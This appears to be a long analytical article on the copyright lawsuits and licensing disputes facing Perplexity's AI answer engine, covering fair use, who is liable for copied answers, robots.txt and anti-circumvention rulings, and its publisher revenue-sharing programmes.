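Perplexity's case that it needs to copy articles is mixed. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the judges held that "ease is not a justification for copying." Perplexity often has no free alternative, because a newspaper with an exclusive may be the only source of a fact. That would help Perplexity explain why it needs the article, but exclusives are also the stories for which an answer could harm the publisher most.

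The Ross decision does not bind judges in Manhattan, and Ross's software wrote no text of its own. Lawyers disagree about how much the decision should matter elsewhere. Kevin Madigan (2026) argued for rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court did fair use a disservice. Law360 reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test the court's reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately.

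Four weeks before the Ross decision, the US government took OpenAI's side in the consolidated suits before Judge Stein. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) begins with the national interest in a competitive AI industry. It addresses only "the use of copyrighted works at the training stage", as quoted in Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*. That makes it much less useful to Perplexity than to OpenAI, because Srinivas's main argument is that Perplexity doesn't train models on copyrighted works.

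One part of the filing could still help Srinivas. The government called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). Under that theory, large amounts of AI-written material can harm an author's market even if no single output copies the author's work. A court that accepted the theory might let publishers count visits lost to lawful short summaries as market harm, along with visits lost to infringing ones.

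On 2 November 2026, publishers asserting 10.8 million works were still waiting for Stein to rule on summary judgment in OpenAI's case, which can settle a claim without a trial, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The news organisations have urged him not to find that training on their work is fair use. They say the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

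A ruling by Stein would not bind the judges in Perplexity's cases, though a Second Circuit decision on appeal would. If he rules only on training, the ruling may matter little to Perplexity, whichever side wins. The Times's complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft also covers chatbots that look up articles through Bing, and a decision on that part would be much more relevant to the Times's dispute with Perplexity.

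### Who presses the button

When an answer reproduces an article, Perplexity's first defence is that the user made the copy. Srinivas made an early version of this argument when he discussed prompt engineering, which means wording a request carefully to get a particular output. He was partly saying that such answers are unusual, but Perplexity's lawyers have turned his point into an argument about causation.

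This argument rests on the same Cablevision decision as the point about buffers. Cablevision let customers record television programmes on machines at its own premises instead of on a box at home. Studios and networks sued it for making the recordings. The Second Circuit held that the customer made each copy by choosing a programme and pressing record, although Cablevision had built the system, ran it and decided which channels to carry. The court contrasted a machine that automatically carries out a command with a shop employee who makes a photocopy on request.

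In the April brief, Perplexity's lawyers say the answer engine works the same way, in that a user types a request for an article and the software responds without anyone at the company stepping in. The comparison works quite well for a prompt that names an article and asks for its contents, because the user has chosen the work to be copied, much as a Cablevision customer chose an episode.

Most questions don't name an article. Someone who asks why the bridge is closed hasn't chosen a newspaper or asked for its sentences. Perplexity's software picks the sources, and the model produces the wording. The lawyers themselves cite *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), in which the Second Circuit found volitional conduct where a system retrieved copyrighted material without a specific request from the user. If an ordinary question produced several paragraphs of the bridge story, that case might help the newspaper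 more than Perplexity.

The newspapers replied in May 2026 that Perplexity built the system with copied news. That can't be a complete answer, because Cablevision had built its system too. But Cablevision had licences to transmit the programmes, and its machines played them back without composing anything. The judges also left open whether a company could be directly liable for a copy someone else made if it contributed enough to it. The newspapers' argument fits that open question fairly well.

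A later Supreme Court case, *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), also gives them some support. Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet, and a subscriber started each stream with a click. The Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes publicly. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, relying on the volitional conduct rule. The case concerned public performance, however, and lower courts have continued to apply the rule to copying. Perplexity's lawyers do not cite *Aereo* in either brief.

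If users make the copies, the publishers have to rely on secondary liability, which the Supreme Court made much harder to prove in March 2026. Record companies led by Sony had sued Cox, an internet provider, over music that its subscribers pirated. As Perplexity's lawyers describe the decision, a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement." A plaintiff can show this intent by proving either that the company encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to it. A company is no longer liable just because it knew about infringement and failed to stop it.

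Perplexity changed its argument in response to Cox. Its lawyers had said in February that the company did not know of users copying particular articles, and in April they said that it did not intend users to copy them. They also argued that Cox had removed the basis for Stein's 2025 ruling, which let a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI go forward.

It would be difficult to claim that an answer engine is tailored to infringement, because it has so many lawful uses. "Skip the links" is also weak evidence of encouragement, because telling people not to visit a website is different from telling them to copy an article. The newspapers also plead vicarious liability, which requires them to show that Perplexity could supervise the infringement and had a direct financial interest in it. The lawyers dispute the financial interest.

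Together, Cablevision and Cox could leave only the user responsible. The lawyers say that in the newspapers' examples, that user was probably the newspaper or its counsel. A newspaper doesn't infringe its own copyright by extracting its article, so the secondary claim needs evidence that other people did the same.

### Eleven works and the user logs

The examples in the two complaints are good evidence that Perplexity can reproduce an article, but poor evidence of who caused it to. According to the April brief, ten of the eleven registered works appeared after someone asked Sonar, the developers' interface, for the contents of a particular article. The other came from a query that included an article's title, which is a little closer to what an ordinary reader might type. Perplexity's lawyers add that the newspapers have not disclosed how many attempts they made.

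The brief's counts are not fully reliable, though. Its figure for Tribune registrations without an example is off by five, apparently because the lawyers also subtracted the Times's works. They also say that the complaints describe three more Tribune articles and six more Times articles without identifying a registration, but then refer to "these seven articles." Neither error changes the main point that there are few examples.

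In April 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to produce its user logs, which should be better evidence than prompts written for a lawsuit. By comparing the answers with their archives, the publishers could find out how often long runs of their text appear, which articles they come from, and whether the user had asked for the article or only about its subject. Even a low rate could matter, because at 100 million answers a month, one near-verbatim answer in 100,000 would be a thousand a month.

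The results could also favour Perplexity. If copied passages turned up almost only when people asked for them, the comparison with Cablevision would look much stronger, and the newspapers' inference from eleven examples to millions of works would look weak. Logs that recorded clicks would also help to test what Srinivas says about the news, because researchers could count how many people ask about current events and then open a source. The logs would probably be less useful for the secondary claim, because after Cox the publishers have to prove what Perplexity intended, and user behaviour is only indirect evidence of that.

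## Crawling, licensing and revenue sharing

Software has to fetch an article before Perplexity can index or summarise it. Several publishers say the fetching continued after they had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers. Srinivas has disputed both the accusation and its legal significance. He has also offered publishers a share of revenue, which he prefers to paying for licences.

### Pages closed to crawlers

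In June 2024 Wired reported that Perplexity was collecting pages from sites whose robots.txt files prohibited this, confirming a finding by Robb Knight, an independent researcher. According to Nieman Lab's *AI search engine Perplexity launches revenue sharing with six news publishers* (2024), Wired had documented an unlabelled crawler visiting several sites owned by Condé Nast, Wired's parent company. The Keyword's *Perplexity announces ad revenue share deal with publishers* put Wired's count at more than 800 visits in three months.

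Srinivas responded in a phone interview reported in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*. "Perplexity is not ignoring the Robot Exclusions Protocol and then lying about it," he said, using the formal name for robots.txt. He said the crawler belonged to another company, which he would not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. Asked whether Perplexity had told that company to stop crawling Wired, he said, "It's complicated." He also said that robots.txt is "not a legal framework" and that publishers and companies like his need a new kind of working relationship because of AI.

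In *Perplexity's grand theft AI*, a column for The Verge, Lopatto objected that Srinivas could have ended the contract or pressed the supplier to honour robots.txt, and had committed to neither. She argued that even if Perplexity broke no rule itself, its product depended on somebody else breaking one. That seems right, and by October Srinivas was telling the Times that Perplexity no longer used crawlers of this kind, so stopping can't have been impossible.

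Later accusations concern Perplexity's own bots. The Times alleges that PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User ignored its robots.txt file and got around a "hard-block", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025). The Times counted more than 175,000 attempts to reach its site in August 2025, or about 5,600 a day. The figure doesn't show how many attempts got through or led to copying.

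Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, investigated Perplexity after customers complained. Nolan (2025) reported in *Perplexity, the $18 billion AI 'answer machine,' wants to play nice* that Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its identity to get past websites' requests not to be crawled. Perplexity says it respects such requests. It also distinguishes crawling from opening a page because a user has just asked for it. Its lawyers make much the same argument about who causes a copied answer.

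### When ignoring a block breaks the law

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention is a separate violation from infringement. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, accused OpenAI of circumvention for crawling pages that robots.txt disallowed.

Judge Stein (2025) dismissed the claim that ignoring robots.txt circumvents an access control in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on 15 December 2025. He held that robots.txt no more controls access to a site than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler needs no password or process to get in. He also held that circumvention requires an act more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer than disregarding a request. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI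 key copyright litigation ruling*, calls this the first decision on the question in AI copyright litigation.

So Srinivas was largely right about the legal force of robots.txt, at least under this statute. But the ruling doesn't make the copying lawful. OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss Ziff Davis's claims that it infringed by copying the articles. A robots.txt file can still help prove that a company knew the owner objected. The file may matter more in Tokyo, where Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun are each seeking ¥2.2 billion. Nolan writes that Japan's permission for AI to use copyrighted works has limits when a company ignores a publisher's technical safeguards.

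In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It said the scrapers took Reddit posts from Google's search results because they couldn't get them from Reddit. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), the three companies opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and says the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

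Perplexity's lawyers replied that buying scraped data is not circumvention. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that the lawyers complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between the company and any wrongdoing. A heading in Perplexity's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) states that Reddit does not allege that Perplexity "scraped" anything.

Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead on 31 July 2026. The barrier at issue was SearchGuard, which Google uses to tell people from bots through CAPTCHAs and similar tests. The defendants said it couldn't control access to pages that any human could open. Engelmayer compared it to a front door with facial recognition that lets residents in and keeps other visitors out, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also found it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented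 SearchGuard directly, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself.

Perplexity therefore still faces claims for circumvention and civil conspiracy. SerpApi also faces one for supplying a circumvention tool, though Engelmayer dismissed a related claim about tools that defeat controls on copying. He also dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against both companies because federal copyright law displaces them. Engelmayer ruled only on motions by Perplexity and SerpApi, so he decided nothing about Oxylabs or AWMProxy, and he assumed that Reddit's allegations were true. The case was still pending in November, when Perplexity gave up on hiring a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

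Newspapers can't automatically make the same claim as Reddit, which could rely on Google's SearchGuard because its contract with Google required protection against unauthorised access. A federal court in California dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences. The Times has its own hard block, and if it works as the complaint suggests, it is closer to Engelmayer's analogy of a door than to Stein's analogy of a sign. But the Times has not sued Perplexity for circumvention. The December complaints also did not use the federal anti-hacking statute, which one lawyer told Bloomberg Law could offer publishers a viable path.

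Other AI companies had bought licences from Reddit. On damages, Engelmayer accepted that scraping could have cost Reddit a sale by leaving Perplexity with no reason to buy a licence.

### "Inspired by Spotify"

Srinivas appeared at the Wall Street Journal's technology conference on 23 October 2024, two days after the newspaper's publisher sued Perplexity. He said he was surprised by the suit and would "love to have a commercial contract", according to *Perplexity seeks news allies as it challenges Google*, an AFP report in The Star. Perplexity would sell advertising and share the revenue with publishers "in a manner inspired by Spotify", rather than pay a fixed licence fee. Spotify pays music's rights holders out of its revenue, roughly according to how often people play their songs. "I don't think just licensing content is the solution," Srinivas said, and he wanted publishers to benefit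 from Perplexity's financial success too.

Perplexity had already announced such a scheme that July, the Publishers' Program, with Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune, Entrepreneur, the Texas Tribune and Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com. The launch came about a month after the Forbes and Wired stories, though Dmitry Shevelenko, the chief business officer, told Nieman Lab that the company had been developing the programme since well before they appeared. He also argued that OpenAI paid lump sums only to big names with the lawyers to sue, while Perplexity's programme would be open to all. That is a fair point in favour of revenue sharing, since a small newsroom has little hope of negotiating a large licence.

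A publisher in the programme earns money when an answer cites one of its pages and carries an advertisement. Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers' share of ad revenue* explains that each publisher has a set percentage, which Perplexity multiplies by the number of that publisher's pages cited. Perplexity caps the total it pays on any one answer, and two publishing executives told Digiday that the cap was 25%.

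Suppose 1,000 people ask about the Harrow Street bridge and the ads beside the answers bring in $30. Each answer cites five pages, and members get 10% for each of their pages. The members' shares add up to 30%, which is over the cap, so Perplexity has to reduce them. The table shows the result if it reduces them evenly. All these figures are invented except the cap.

| Source | In the programme | Pages cited | Share before cap | Share after cap | Payment |
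|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City newspaper | Yes | 2 | 20% | 16.7% | $5.00 |
| National magazine | Yes | 1 | 10% | 8.3% | $2.50 |
| Local news site | No | 2 | None | None | $0 |
| Perplexity | | | | 75% | $22.50 |

At half a cent an answer, the newspaper would need 200,000 answers to make $1,000. The local site gets nothing, although Perplexity used as many of its pages as the newspaper's. A publisher earns the same for a citation whether the answer took one date from the article or followed it paragraph by paragraph. Copyright doesn't require Perplexity to pay for using an article as a source. The publishers are suing over borrowed expression, for which the scheme pays nothing extra.

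### From advertising to subscriptions

More than a dozen further media companies, including the Los Angeles Times and the Independent, joined in December 2024, a month after the ads started. In Digiday's *Q&A with Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships*, Chan said partners were starting to receive money. She also said that membership did not affect how high a publisher's pages ranked. Two of the executives who spoke to Digiday about the terms did not expect significant revenue soon, but they thought the offer was worth considering, partly because AI companies were taking online content for free anyway.

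In August 2025 Perplexity added a second scheme, built around Comet, its web browser with an AI assistant. Comet Plus, a subscription, would cost $5 a month, and 80% of that would go to publishers. Srinivas said the company had allocated $42.5 million for "a group of trusted publishers and journalists", according to ETCentric's *Perplexity Launches Publisher Revenue Sharing for AI Search* (2025). Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reported that the money would come from sales of Comet Plus and of the more expensive Pro and Max plans, which include it. About 885,000 people would have to subscribe to Comet Plus alone for a year to generate $42.5 million for publishers.

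Comet Plus pays for three kinds of use:

- a person visits the publisher's site in Comet;
- Comet cites the publisher in answer to a search;
- the assistant uses the publisher's material to complete a task.

Comet Plus opened in October 2025 with the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, Fortune, CNN, Condé Nast and the French newspapers Le Monde and Le Figaro, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity announces Comet Plus with major news publishers*. Condé Nast had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter the year before. Condé Nast's deal gave subscribers access to paywalled articles from titles including Wired.

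Nobody outside the deals knows how much publishers have received. In Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*, Chan said "Checks have gone out" but wouldn't give figures, and conceded that the advertising share was "not a humongous number yet". She thought publishers could make "millions" from Comet Plus. The $42.5 million is the amount set aside, not the amount paid.

Perplexity has since moved away from advertising, so the revenue-sharing model Srinivas described at the conference can have little or no ad revenue left to share. Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving up ads because they could make users distrust its answers. Accounts of that report disagree about timing. The Keyword's *Perplexity phases out ads on its AI search platform* says the phase-out began in late 2025 and that there were no plans to resume, while Campaign Asia's *Perplexity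 pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI* says the company will wind the programme down by the end of 2026. One executive didn't rule out a return, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*.

According to TechRound, Perplexity once justified the ads by saying that subscriptions alone didn't bring in enough to support revenue sharing with publishers. Publishers now depend on subscriptions for their share. The change may well have been good for users, but it exposes a weakness in the idea that Perplexity and publishers grow together. A publisher paid a percentage of revenue takes on part of Perplexity's business risk but has no say in the decisions that determine the publisher's income.

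### The right to refuse

The publishers' main objection is that Srinivas proposes terms of payment for something they haven't agreed to sell. Copyright normally lets an owner refuse to sell or hold out for a price. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2025) says that Perplexity copied its work over its "express and repeated objections". CNN said "there is no free option", as quoted in TheWrap's *CNN Sues Perplexity for Unlawfully Distributing News Content, AI Company Responds*. It said it would prefer sensible licensing, but that a company that refuses will have to pay damages instead.

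The comparison with Spotify helps the publishers. Spotify shares revenue under licences, and musicians can leave, as Taylor Swift did when she withdrew her albums from 2014 to 2017. If Spotify had kept streaming them without paying her, few people would have called that revenue sharing. A newspaper that turns Perplexity down gives up the money, but according to the Times, its articles may still end up in Perplexity's index.

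Perplexity has to reply that its copying is fair use, which requires no permission. On that view, the revenue share is a voluntary payment, and publishers who refuse it lose nothing they were entitled to. The argument is consistent, but the offer can't settle the legal dispute, because if the copying isn't fair use, a share that Perplexity sets by itself is no substitute for the publishers' consent.

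Some content owners have earned much more by selling licences. Reddit made agreements worth $203 million in 2024 with companies including OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* (2025). Perplexity accuses Reddit of suing to renegotiate those agreements.

### Does an offer to pay undermine fair use?

CNN and Perplexity negotiated a term sheet for a Comet Plus partnership, effective 1 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *CNN sues Perplexity for copying 17,000 works in landmark AI copyright case*. Perplexity announced CNN as a launch partner, but the two never reached a final agreement. CNN says one sticking point was how far Perplexity could use its content in answers, so they were arguing over control as well as money. The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks the failed negotiations "could doom a defense of fair use".

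Perplexity's deals with publishers probably couldn't be used as evidence that it believed it was infringing copyright. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had offered to pay for the right to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The publisher refused, and the group released the song anyway. The Supreme Court did not hold the offer against them, because it might only have been an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. The Second Circuit ruled similarly in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). Dorling Kindersley had failed to agree a fee for Grateful Dead concert posters and printed much smaller versions in an illustrated history of the band. The court found fair use and said that willingness to pay for a licence did not rule it out.

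Perplexity's deals with publishers are more dangerous to it as evidence of a licensing market. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles was not fair use, partly because publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to make copies. Lost licence fees count as harm only if the market is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, because otherwise every unpaid use would count. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases refused to count lost fees for training licences, but Perplexity already pays some publishers when an answer cites them, so it will have trouble arguing that nobody sells permission for that use.

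Perplexity has two replies to the licensing evidence. Comet Plus gives subscribers access to paywalled articles, so part of what Perplexity pays publishers is for access, which it might need to buy even if all its copying were fair. And under *Bill Graham*, an owner can't defeat a transformative use just by offering to license it. The value of the licensing evidence therefore depends heavily on whether a court finds that Perplexity's answers serve a different purpose from the articles.

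The Getty Images deal of October 2025 is weaker evidence for the publishers because it lets Perplexity display Getty's pictures, which is little guide to the price of using a news story to write an answer. Nathan Barksdale, Perplexity's legal chief, told Bloomberg Law that the deal "unlocks more than what fair use alone can provide", which avoids admitting that Perplexity needed a licence.

Barksdale's explanation would be harder to use against CNN. According to Knobbe Martens, the licence under discussion would have given Comet Plus subscribers access to CNN's paywalled content, and CNN alleges that certain prompts in Perplexity's browser let users get round the same paywall. If CNN can prove that, Perplexity was giving users free access to content it had been negotiating to license.
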